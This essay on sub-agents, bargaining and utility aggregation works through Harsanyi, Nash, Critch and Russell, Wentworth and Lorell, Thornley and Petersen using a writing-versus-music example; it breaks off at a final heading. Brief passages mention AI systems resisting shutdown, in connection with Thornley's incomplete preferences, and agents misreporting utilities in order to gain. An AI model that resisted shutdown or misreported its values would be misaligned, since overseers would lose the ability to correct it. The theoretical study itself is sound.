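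M refuses to help W remove R completely, because M would then be alone with a stronger rival. But if the two of them could only halve R's power, from 5 to 2.5, both would gain. M's share would rise from 25 hours to 32, and W's from 33 to 42. R would still be strong enough to stop W from ruling alone, so M would be safe for the moment. The sub-agents might then fight again, since the new balance could give another of them a reason to attack.

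Sub-agents can also gain strength through practice. Suppose all the sub-agents know that training will raise R's power from 5 to 8 by spring, and that R will then remove both W and M. W wants to remove R now, but it needs M's help and can't make a binding promise to spare M afterwards. M expects to lose everything whichever of them wins. If M helps W, W may remove it at once, but if M does nothing, it keeps its 25 hours a month until spring. M therefore does nothing, and R takes over even though both rivals foresaw this.

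## The case that sub-agents merge into one utility function

M let R grow strong enough to remove it because W couldn't make a binding promise to spare M afterwards. If W and M merged into a single agent that valued both writing and music, W would no longer exist as a separate agent that could break the promise.

A merger would also have stopped W from attacking in the ten-month example. An agent that replaced W and M in month one could give each activity 500 hours, ten more than either sub-agent expected from the fight.

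The mathematical case for merging is strong. Most of the disagreement is about whether sub-agents could ever create such an agent and trust it.

### Why a good deal maximises a weighted sum

In a standoff, the person might spend 45 hours a month on writing and 40 on music, and lose 15 to dithering. The writing sub-agent (W) and the music sub-agent (M) would both prefer 52 hours of writing and 48 of music, so they have reason to keep bargaining until neither can gain unless the other loses. The outcomes where that is true make up the Pareto frontier.

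We can plot each possible plan as a point on a graph, with W's expected utility on the horizontal axis and M's on the vertical. If W and M can choose between two plans at random, with any odds they like, they can reach any point on the straight line between the two plans' points. The reachable points then form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points.

If the set of utilities the sub-agents can reach is convex, one can draw a straight line through any point on its frontier so that every reachable point is on the line or behind it. The slope of the line gives a weight for each sub-agent, and no other plan has a higher weighted sum of utilities than the plan at that point. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves this for an agent that acts for several "principals", such as a robot that serves a family. An agent that always picks the plan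 with the highest weighted sum maximises expected utility, and the weighted sum is its utility function.

The argument works only if W and M can toss a coin. Suppose switching between activities wastes so much time that the person has only three options for the month: 100 hours of writing, 100 of music, or 40 of each. Without a coin, the mixed month is on the frontier, because any change would hurt either W or M. But no weights select it, because if the weights add up to 1, the mixed month scores 40 and at least one of the other two options scores 50 or more. A fair coin toss between those two gives each side an expected 50 hours, so neither has any reason to accept the mixed month.

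The weights also have to stay the same from one decision to the next. Over an ordinary month and a month of building work, the coalition's rule of splitting the hours equally gives W 67 hours of writing and M 100 hours of music. The merged agent with the utility function 2w + m writes for the first month and plays music for the second, so W gets 100 hours of writing and M still gets 100 hours of music.

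A reader of Ngo's *Coalitional agency* objected that two merging agents will want a result on the Pareto frontier, and that only mergers that produce an expected utility maximiser with a weighted sum of their utilities reach it. Wentworth's essays argue toward the same conclusion from contracts among sub-agents that can veto each other.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had already reached the weighted sum by a different route. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was interested in how the good of a society depends on the good of its members, but his theorem applies to any whole with parts. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its assumptions in terms of lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a known probability:

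1. Each part ranks lotteries in line with the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The whole does so too.
3. If every part ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the whole. If some part also ranks it strictly higher, the whole ranks it strictly higher.

If all three hold, the whole ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, with a positive weight for each part. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

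The axioms come in several versions, and *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses one with four axioms. An agent must be able to compare any two lotteries. If it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C. Small enough changes in probability must not reverse a strict preference. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of some third lottery into both must not change which it prefers. Critics of the theorem most often reject this last axiom, called independence.

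Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give a proof that needs very little mathematics, and a version of it works for W and M. Compare two coin tosses:

- The first gives 60 hours of writing and 40 of music on heads, and no hours of either on tails.
- The second gives 60 hours of writing and no music on heads, and 40 hours of music and no writing on tails.

W has an even chance of 60 hours in both tosses, so it doesn't mind which one the person takes. M has an even chance of 40 hours in both, so it doesn't mind either. By the third assumption, the merged agent must rank the two tosses equally. If U(w, m) is the merged agent's utility, and U(0, 0) is set to 0, this means that

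U(60, 40) = U(60, 0) + U(0, 40).

The same reasoning works for every other timetable, so the merged agent's utility is always an amount for the writing plus an amount for the music. M is indifferent between lotteries that offer only writing, so the merged agent must rank those exactly as W does. The amount for writing is therefore W's utility times a positive weight, and the amount for music is M's utility times another.

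An agent that breaks the rule can choose one option when all its parts prefer another. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay about how one AI system might serve many people, uses this point against adding a separate term for equality. Suppose a merged agent adds up the hours of writing and music, then subtracts half the difference between them. It must choose between a coin toss for all 100 hours and a timetable of 45 hours each, with ten wasted. Either result of the toss scores 100 − 50 = 50, and the timetable scores 90, so the agent picks the timetable. W and M both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected 50 hours.

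One reader of that essay replied that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises. For sub-agents, the natural one to doubt is Harsanyi's second assumption, that the whole follows the axioms of expected utility, since this is much of what someone who expects a merger has to show. The argument from the Pareto frontier is the better argument for merger because it doesn't assume this. It starts with two sides that want a good deal and ends with an expected utility maximiser.

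A better-known objection to Harsanyi does not apply here. As Greaves explains, the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had shown only that overall good is a sum of the utilities that represent people's choices between lotteries, which might not measure how well anybody's life is going. But W's utility only describes what W pushes the person to do, which is all the theorem requires.

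### What the weights do to the timetable

If the merged agent gives writing a weight of 0.6 and music 0.4, how it divides its 100 hours depends on the shape of the two utility functions. When utility equals the number of hours, each hour of writing adds 0.6 to the merged utility and each hour of music adds 0.4, so writing gets all 100 hours.

If each side's utility is the square root of its hours, the merged agent adds hours of writing until another hour would be worth no more than the hour of music it replaces. This happens when the ratio of writing hours to music hours is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which gives writing about 69 hours and music about 31.

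| Weight on writing | Utility equal to hours | Utility equal to the square root of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 writing, 100 music | 31 writing, 69 music |
| 0.5 | Any split of the 100 hours | 50 writing, 50 music |
| 0.6 | 100 writing, 0 music | 69 writing, 31 music |
| 0.8 | 100 writing, 0 music | 94 writing, 6 music |

With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from all writing to all music. If the weights are unequal, the merged agent chooses one end of the line, and if they are equal, it is indifferent between all the points on it. With square-root utilities, the frontier bulges outwards, and the merged agent has a single best point for each pair of weights.

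### How power sets the weights

Pareto optimality alone doesn't determine the weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. Each side compares an offer with its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed.

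In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing a deal once the disagreement point is known. Each side's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point, and the rule picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. Nash showed that only this rule satisfies four conditions: the deal is on the Pareto frontier, two sides in identical positions get the same, rescaling either side's utilities doesn't change the deal, and removing options the two wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change it either. The third condition is useful for W and M because the size of their units is arbitrary.

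Suppose W would win a fight with probability 0.7, and the fight would use up 20 of the month's 100 hours. W then expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 hours from fighting, and M expects 24. A peaceful deal would save the 20 hours. With linear utilities, the product of the two sides' gains is largest if each gets ten of those hours, which makes the split 66 hours of writing and 34 of music.

With square-root utilities, the same odds lead to about 68 hours of writing and 32 of music. A merged agent chooses this split if its weight on writing is just under 0.6. So W's advantage in a fight gives it a larger weight in the merger, even though no fight takes place.

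The weights then continue to reflect the balance of power on the day of the merger. In the ten-month example, W and M each get 500 hours under Nash's rule if they merge in month one, when they are equally strong. If they wait until month two, when M could expect 792 hours from a fight and W only 88, M gets 802 of the remaining 900 hours and W gets 98.

M would therefore like to delay. But W would attack in month one if it expected this, so M does better by accepting 500 immediately. The shift in power that caused the fight gives both sides a reason to merge before it happens.

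### When W and M expect different things

So far W and M have agreed on the probability of every event. If they disagree, fixed weights are no longer enough, and a merged agent should change its priorities as events unfold.

In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

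A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, cutting the cake in half has the highest weighted sum whatever the colour. If her weight is above two thirds, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below a third, Bob always does. Even at the two borderline weights, where two options tie, one of the owners can expect no more than 20.

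Critch and Russell worked out that the agent must instead use each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that side. It must also multiply each side's weight by the probability that side assigned to what the agent has since observed, so the weights shift towards the side that predicted better.

Suppose W and M merge with equal weights while the person is waiting to hear from a publisher. W assigns a probability of 0.8 to the publisher accepting the manuscript, and M assigns 0.2. If the publisher accepts, W's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and M's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so these are equivalent to 0.8 and 0.2. With square-root utilities, writing now gets 94 hours a month and music gets 6. If the publisher rejects the manuscript, writing gets 6 hours and music gets 94.

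Both sides prefer this arrangement beforehand to an equal split, which is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each. Each side believes it has a 0.8 chance of getting 94 hours and a 0.2 chance of getting 6, which is worth about 8.2 to it. The merger works like a bet that both expect to win, and Critch argues that the two sides must agree to shifts of this kind or miss gains that both could have had.

A merger can thus drift towards one side, and both sides can have agreed to this in advance. Suppose the person sends out a second book, and W and M again put its chance of success at 0.8 and 0.2. If the publisher accepts it, the weights move to about 0.94 and 0.06, which leaves M less than half an hour of music a month. Someone who first met the person at that point might conclude that W had taken over.

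The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. Critch proves it by imagining a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in. In one, W's beliefs are correct and writing is the right thing to pursue. In the other, M's beliefs are correct and music is the right thing to pursue. As the agent sees evidence that it lives in W's world, it leans towards writing. Critch also suggests, as an interpretation for which he doesn't claim evidence, that if a person's mind works roughly like this, the shift might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

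The weights shift only if W and M still disagree after each has learned what the other believes. If they have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every outcome, so the ratio of their weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's formula. Parts of one mind that share all their information may have little to bet on unless they interpret the same facts differently, as a hopeful W and a gloomy M might do with a letter from a publisher.

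The two sides also have to keep respecting the deal after one of them has lost the bet. M's 6 hours of music are worth about 2.4 to it, but if it could still start a fight with an even chance of winning 80 hours, its expected value would be about 4.5.

### Cakes, coin tosses and false reports

Ngo's first objection in *Coalitional agency* also involves Alice, Bob and cake, but here each extra cake is worth as much as the one before. If Alice and Bob merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it can give Alice every cake, give Bob every cake, or weigh them equally and not care who gets any of them. Ngo finds all three options unsatisfactory. The indifferent agent is especially fragile, because the tiniest incentive could make it give every cake to one of them.

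One reply was that agents with linear utilities wouldn't mind this fragility as much as Ngo supposes. Suppose that each month either writing or music is 10% more productive than usual, with equal chances. An indifferent agent spends all 100 of the month's hours on the more productive activity, so W and M each have an even chance of getting the equivalent of 110 ordinary hours, or 55 on average. Splitting the hours equally would give each an average of 52.5. Both would choose the fragile agent, provided that each was equally likely to be favored.

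If W and M want a particular split, they can reach it in expectation by tossing a coin before they merge. To get the equivalent of 66 and 34 hours, they use a coin that favours W with probability 0.66, and the result decides whether they become an agent that only writes or one that only plays music. The reader who argued from the Pareto frontier suggested this, but added that it would seldom be necessary. Most real preferences are more complicated than a linear preference for cake, so the frontier is probably curved, and W and M can then get the split they want by choosing weights alone.

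Ngo answered that an agent that prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results is not an expected utility maximiser. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* had made a similar point with two agents, where one wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants 90% turned into staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning a fight, so neither would agree to a universe certain to go to its rival, but both would agree to an even lottery. The commenter concluded that expected utility maximisation isn't "closed under bargaining", because two expected utility maximisers can want a deal that no single maximiser would choose.

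The two sides in the paperclip case can still toss their coin first and build an expected utility maximiser afterwards. The commenter accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the original agents have to choose the odds themselves and the agent they build doesn't reflect what they jointly wanted. That seems a minor defect if the question is what W and M become, since a single agent with a single utility function is in charge after the toss.

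A more serious problem is that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out, as Ngo pointed out. If M loses a fair toss for the month, it gets no music by keeping its word, while a fight would give it an expected 40 hours. A curved frontier removes the need for the toss but not the temptation to back out, as M's position after the publisher's letter shows, so a merger works only if the loser can no longer act on its own.

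Ngo also objected that agents can't observe each other's utilities directly. They have to ask each other, and any of them may lie. A weighted sum of utilities isn't incentive-compatible, meaning that a participant can sometimes do better by misreporting its utilities or breaking the rule.

Suppose W and M merge with equal weights, and both measure their utility on a scale from 0 for no hours to 1 for all 100. If both honestly report that their utility is the square root of their share of the hours, each gets 50 hours. But M could falsely claim that anything under 70 hours is worthless to it and that 70 hours are as good as 100. The merged agent would then give M exactly 70 hours, 20 more than if M had been honest, because this scores 1 for music and about 0.55 for writing, while giving W all 100 hours would score only 1. W can make the same claim about writing, but the merged agent can't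 give both of them 70 hours, and one may end up with nothing.

Critch lists this among the unsolved problems of his approach. He notes that a player may also exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. In the linear example, M expected 24 hours from a fight because it had a 0.3 probability of winning. If M persuaded W that the odds were even, Nash's rule would give M 50 hours instead of 34.

### Who builds the merged agent

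Ngo's reply to the argument from the Pareto frontier concerns who would run the merged agent. He compares the merger to a marriage. If each partner makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes act inconsistently, so the result won't be on the frontier. One partner could avoid this by making every decision and giving full weight to the other's wishes. But once that partner has all the power, they have no reason to keep considering those wishes, and the other partner can foresee this. Both may therefore prefer to keep some power and accept the waste. If W and M can merge only by letting W draw up every timetable, M would be foolish to agree.

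Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a way around this that he called secure joint construction and credited to Tim Freeman. Two AI systems build a new one together, each watching the whole process so that both know exactly what program it runs. The old systems then hand over everything they control and shut down, so neither has to trust the other to keep a promise.

Ngo accepted that this would work for systems whose programs contain an explicit utility function, since the builders could read the two functions and combine them. But many systems don't contain one. If a system is a neural network that nobody can interpret, its rival can watch every step of the construction and still not know what goals the result will have.

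He thought an agent could gain by lying even when its utility function is explicit. It might claim that it gets very angry without cake, then rebuild itself to make this true. The other side would inspect the new program, find the anger and concede more cake. One reply was that both sides should look at records of how each system was trained instead of relying on what it has become, and that a very intelligent system could probably work out what its rival had originally wanted. Ngo doubted this, because an equally intelligent rival would work as hard to hide its goals as the other worked to find them.

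He did accept that simple, visible goals make mergers easier. Companies merge regularly, and they come close to having an explicit utility function, which is to maximise shareholder value. Spain came together partly through a royal marriage, and Ngo suggests this worked because the fairly simple interests of the royal families stood in for the messy interests of whole countries. These cases support the idea that agents with clear goals can merge. They are weaker evidence that the original goals survive, even in part, since a company that buys another may soon close it down.

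Parts of a human mind would struggle to do any of this. A person's wish to write has no utility function that a rival could read, and it can't shut itself down and hand its influence to a replacement. A publisher's contract could hold the person to 69 hours of writing and 31 of music, the timetable a merged agent might have chosen. But W and M would both still exist, and each could press for more hours once the contract ended.

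## Sub-agents with vetoes: whether contracts make them act as one

W and M would have less need of a publisher's contract if each could veto changes to the timetable, so that it changed only when at least one of them gained and neither lost. In 2019 John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argued that there is nothing wrong with the preferences such vetoes produce, although no utility function describes them. Four years later he argued that the holders of the vetoes would bargain them away until they behaved like one agent with one utility function. Several critics think his earlier view was closer to the truth.

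### A committee that nobody can exploit

Suppose the person currently writes for 45 hours a month, plays music for 45 and wastes 10. Both sub-agents would accept a change to 50 hours of each activity. From there, M would veto a change to 60 hours of writing and 40 of music. But if the person had started with 60 and 40, W would have vetoed a change to 50 of each. So the person keeps whichever of these two timetables they already have.

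This differs from indifference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tells the two apart by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. The committee has one too, since W would still veto the equal timetable if a cancelled meeting added an hour of writing to it.

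The committee's preferences are incomplete because they have gaps, and no utility function fits them. The committee prefers 50 hours each to 45 hours each, but it doesn't rank the 60–40 timetable above or below either one. A utility function would therefore have to give the 60–40 timetable the same utility as both, which is impossible because 50 hours each must have a higher utility than 45 hours each.

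The standard argument against strange preferences is that somebody could exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person will pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, minus the payments. This can't happen to the committee, because if a round of swaps led back to the original timetable minus a fee, W or M would have lost something at one of the steps and vetoed that step.

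In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth constructs a veto committee for any preferences without loops by plotting the options on a graph with one axis per member. The agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on every axis. Timetables for W and M need two axes, and more complicated preferences need more, but a finite committee is always enough for a finite number of options.

Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders exchange goods only if neither loses, so the market as a whole wastes nothing, but it has no utility function because its choices depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. He thought people might be similar. If an AI could scan a whole human brain and work out its preferences, he would sooner bet on it finding several optimisers that negotiate with each other than on it finding one. A reader added that the vetoes needn't be literal, as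 long as some sub-agents are strong enough to block a particular decision.

### Two blocked trades and a contract

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded Wentworth that he had overlooked something. Traders can also sign contracts about future trades, and these might turn a market into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth worked this out with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?*, where the two of them have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

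| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza and get three offers to swap whatever they have for another pizza. They accept only if both prefer the new one, so John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If John accepted the first kind of swap and David accepted the second, they could sometimes end up with pepperoni instead of mushroom.

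Suppose each offer is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The three offers can then come in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely sequences. With both vetoes, John and David end with mushroom only if the first offer is mushroom and each of the other two is mushroom or anchovy, which happens in four sequences. The table gives the number of sequences that lead to each pizza.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives way | Both give way |
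|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both give way, they get less mushroom and more pepperoni, but also less anchovy, which is David's second favourite. If David liked anchovy almost as much as sausage, with a utility of 3.9, he would refuse this deal.

They can solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability q, decided by a single draw when they sign. The expected number of sequences that end in anchovy is 13(1 − q) + 7q, or 13 − 6q, which equals the original 9 if q is 2/3. The expected number for pepperoni is then 13 × 1/3 + 19 × 2/3 = 17, up from 14, while mushroom falls from 4 to 1. Both men therefore gain, however much David likes anchovy.

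### Which preferences are stable

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example with a condition they call strong incompleteness. An agent has strongly incomplete preferences if it prefers some option B to an option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. For W and M, A could be 45 hours each, B 50 hours each and C the 60–40 timetable.

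Their proof has three steps:

1. If preferences are strongly incomplete, a contract can add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common. Some combination leaves C exactly as common as before, so the only effect is to replace some A with B.
2. If preferences aren't strongly incomplete, put options into the same group whenever the agent has no preference between them. If the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second, since any exception would create strong incompleteness. The groups therefore form a ranking, and their positions in it can serve as utilities.
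3. Agents with strongly incomplete preferences always have a contract available that improves matters, so they have reason to keep changing. They stop only when they have a utility function.

The pizza contract gives the pair a utility function whichever way the draw goes. If David gives up his veto, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, they still can't rank pepperoni against anchovy, but both toppings are now above mushroom and below sausage, so the function can give them the same utility.

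In that second case, John and David will sometimes be stuck with anchovy when pepperoni is available. A reader objected that they can therefore still miss gains under the contract. The reply was that the proof needs only one contract that improves on the vetoes, and that the sub-agents can then look for better ones. They settle on one by bargaining, just as they would choose the weights in a merger.

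The utility function in step 2 is also weaker than a merged agent's. It ranks finished pizzas, but it doesn't determine whether the pair would choose pepperoni for certain or a coin toss between sausage and mushroom. An expected utility maximiser needs preferences over such gambles too.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their setup is odd, because John and David ignore the future whenever they accept or refuse a swap but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. The essay suggests that this could happen if a designer or evolution, for example, set the preferences beforehand. Thornley's reply starts from the same oddity.

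### The Caprice Rule

Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences in the hope that the systems wouldn't resist being switched off, but the pizza argument suggested that they would get rid of those preferences.

Before the pizza essay appeared, he had proposed that agents with gaps never choose an option worse than one they have turned down. Under this policy, someone who has swapped the egg for the album will refuse to swap the album for a damaged egg. They have no preference between the album and the damaged egg, so the policy never makes them act against a preference.

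In the pizza example, the agent misses a gain rather than suffering a loss, so Thornley widened the policy into what he called the Caprice Rule. An agent that follows it considers every result it could reach through the available trades. It discards any result if another is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose freely among the rest.

Suppose the person has 45 hours each of writing and music, and can move to a flat near the library, which would change this to 60 of writing and 40 of music. They could rent a rehearsal room only after moving, which would give them 50 of each. M vetoes the flat and W would veto the rehearsal room, so the committee stays at 45 each. Under the Caprice Rule, the person rules out staying at 45 each because 50 each is better for both. They may stop at the flat or go on to the rehearsal room. Because both are allowed,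 they still have no preference between the two timetables and no utility function.

That works for a person who decides as a whole, but not for two sub-agents that each hold a veto. Once the person has moved, W can refuse the rehearsal room and keep 60 hours, leaving M with 40, five fewer than before. So M won't agree to the flat unless something binds W to the second step. The Caprice Rule keeps preferences incomplete, but W and M could follow it only if they first gave up the power to block each step.

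Thornley's second point is that the agent has no reason to change its preferences, whether or not it sees which trades are coming. If it sees them, it can follow the Caprice Rule and lose nothing. If it doesn't, it will miss a gain without ever knowing it, which Thornley compared to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. On his view, the pizza argument shows at most that a far-sighted designer might give a short-sighted agent more complete preferences.

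Even a designer might not bother to give an agent a fixed preference between two options. Suppose a person has no preference between two jobs, A and B. There is an even chance that taking B would later lead to an offer of A with a bonus, and an even chance that taking A would lead to an offer of B with a bonus. If the person takes A with probability p, they miss a better version of the job they took with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Giving them a fixed preference for one job wouldn't change that probability. It helps only if the designer expects one kind of opportunity more often than the other.

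Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they can't tell whether anyone will offer them pepperoni afterwards. Thornley answered that they can treat the swap as a gamble. If there is an even chance of a pepperoni offer, which they would accept, then swapping gives them equal chances of ending up with pepperoni or anchovy. They might have no preference between that gamble and the mushroom pizza, in which case keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake.

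Another reader objected that the gamble never leads to anything they rank below mushroom and sometimes to something they rank above it. Thornley replied that a rule requiring them to take every such gamble would lead to circular preferences.

Philosophers disagree about related cases. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the left box's contents aren't preferable to the right's, because a dollar doesn't settle the choice between egg and album. But the left box offers the same chances of the same two things, plus a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational person must prefer the left box. That would restrict how an agent with gaps in its preferences may gamble, but it wouldn't close the gap between the egg and the album.

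### Petersen's proof, and whether the gaps close anyway

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned the reply to Wentworth and Lorell into a set of theorems. He built on work by Bradley, who argued in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rationality doesn't require complete preferences and proposed a rule for choosing without them. Under this rule, an agent first eliminates every option it likes less than some other option, then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one.

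Petersen adapted this to choices made in sequence. At each point, the agent picks any still-acceptable plan that wasn't worse, at an earlier point, than another of the still-acceptable plans. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even if chance events affect the results. The proof covers agents that make a new plan at every step and agents that predict their own later choices. For the first kind, he had to assume that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that sticks to its first plan avoids such losses by construction.

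The proof holds for any number of choices, which counters Wentworth's suspicion that Thornley's examples worked only because they were small.

One reply to the Caprice Rule was that an agent following it gradually completes its preferences. Whenever the agent chooses between two options it couldn't rank, the choice restricts what it may do later, much as a new preference would. A similar reply to Petersen was that his agent completes its preferences all at once, by picking one of several acceptable plans at the start and then behaving as if it had always preferred that plan.

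Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Thornley describes behaviour that would show the difference, in which an agent swaps A for B, swaps back, and then refuses to swap A for an improved B. An agent with complete preferences that swapped freely in both directions would have to be indifferent between A and B, so it would take the improved B. Thornley accepted that his agent's preferences become complete if it faces a wide enough range of choices, but thought this might take a very long time or never happen.

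If the person picks the 60–40 timetable at random and keeps to it for years, M loses those hours whether or not the person ever comes to prefer writing.

Petersen also considered agents that discover new options. If the options stay the same and only the routes to them change, the gaps in the agent's ranking remain. If new options appear, some gaps may close, but he proved a limit on how many. Suppose the agent can rank any two options within a class but none across classes. The best options from different classes then stay unranked against each other, however many choices the agent faces.

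That limit doesn't cover the pizza committee, because its options don't fall into separate classes. John and David can rank sausage against both mushroom and anchovy, though they can't rank mushroom against anchovy. Similarly, W and M both prefer 50 hours each or a 60–40 split to 30 hours each, but disagree about whether 50 each is better than 60–40. Petersen's main result still holds for them, so they can avoid waste without a utility function as long as they plan together.

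### What stands in the way of a contract

If W and M keep separate vetoes and ignore the future when they use them, they still waste hours that a contract could save. Whether they would sign one depends partly on how much effort it takes to write. There are 101 ways to divide 100 hours between writing and music in whole hours, and W and M disagree about all 5,050 pairs of these divisions. The formula 2w + m would settle every pair, but it wouldn't cover what to do if the person takes up gardening or has a child. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a contract might need to be a policy that responds to news instead of a fixed ranking, which would make it even longer.

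Even firms with lawyers don't write contracts like this. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart report that economists and lawyers generally agree that almost all contracts are incomplete, because it costs too much to foresee every contingency and write down what to do about it. The two economists doubt that cost is the whole explanation. In the pizza example, each man gains only 3/64 of the difference between a mushroom and a pepperoni pizza from the contract, so a little haggling would use up the gain.

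Wentworth and Lorell use their argument to challenge economists, most of whom think that real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If they are right, there are gains that nobody has collected, and anyone who arranged the right contracts could keep a share. "Why ain't you rich yet?" they ask. But those uncollected gains can just as well count against the argument. Markets have courts, banks and people paid to find such deals, and if they still haven't merged into one agent, the parts of a mind are less likely to do so.

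Private information is another obstacle. One reader of the pizza essay cited a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item and can't be sure that the buyer's is higher. No voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, because each can gain by misstating their own.

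Suppose M has Friday evenings and W might offer weekend hours in exchange for them. Each values a Friday evening at anything from 0 to 10 weekend hours, with all values equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Under the best possible arrangement, they swap only if W's value is at least 2.5 hours higher than M's. They miss about 44% of the swaps that would have helped both, though these are the ones with the smallest gains. The obstacle disappears if they know each other's values, as they might if they share a memory.

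John and David also have to sign the contract before the first offer, while both of them want it. Suppose they sign, and then accept a first offer of mushroom. John's promise now can't make pepperoni any more likely, since both men would accept a pepperoni offer anyway. It can only turn his mushroom pizza into an anchovy one, so he would like his veto back. If the first offer had been anchovy, David would have been the one with a reason to back out. Because one of them often regrets the contract after the first offer, they have a commitment problem. The essay assumes that they keep their word.

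Irreversible choices make this worse. Once the person has sold the piano, there may be no later trade valuable enough to compensate M, so M has to get compensation before the sale or trust W to provide it afterward. Complete preferences wouldn't always prevent regret, though. Petersen discusses an agent that learns of a better option only when it can no longer reach it, and notes that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

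John and David may also disagree about which offers to expect. The probability of 2/3 leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged only if all four toppings are equally likely. If David thinks pepperoni will come up much more often, he expects the contract to make him less likely to get anchovy, and there may be no probability that suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance could compensate for this. W and M could do the same over the publisher's letter, but the loser of a bet also has to pay.

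### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Most of these obstacles concern how sub-agents could reach a contract. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asked why an agent with inconsistent preferences should want to change at all. Her *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) nevertheless defended the view that coherence arguments do push agents towards pursuing goals consistently.

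Grace's example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar each time, but it is content with every trade. An observer can take the lost dollar as a reason for the agent to reform, or its contentment as a sign that the dollar doesn't matter. Grace saw nothing in the agent's own preferences that favours the first reading, and asked why it shouldn't become less coherent instead.

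One reply was that people can compare where they are with where they started. Someone might prefer five lovely plates and ten ugly ones to just the five lovely ones, because the set has more plates. They might also prefer five ordinary plates to the mixed set, because the average quality is higher, and the five lovely plates to the ordinary ones. If each swap costs 25 cents, they will soon notice that after three swaps they have the same five plates and 75 cents less. They also care about money, so they have a reason to stop.

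Grace's question is harder to answer for an agent with circular preferences than for W and M. W and M each have a definite goal, and each gains if the person stops wasting ten hours a month, so the person as a whole needs no further reason to change. But this assumes that W and M are agents in their own right. Wentworth's graph can represent gaps in a person's preferences as a committee even if the person contains no sub-agents that could agree to a contract.

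### Which claims survive

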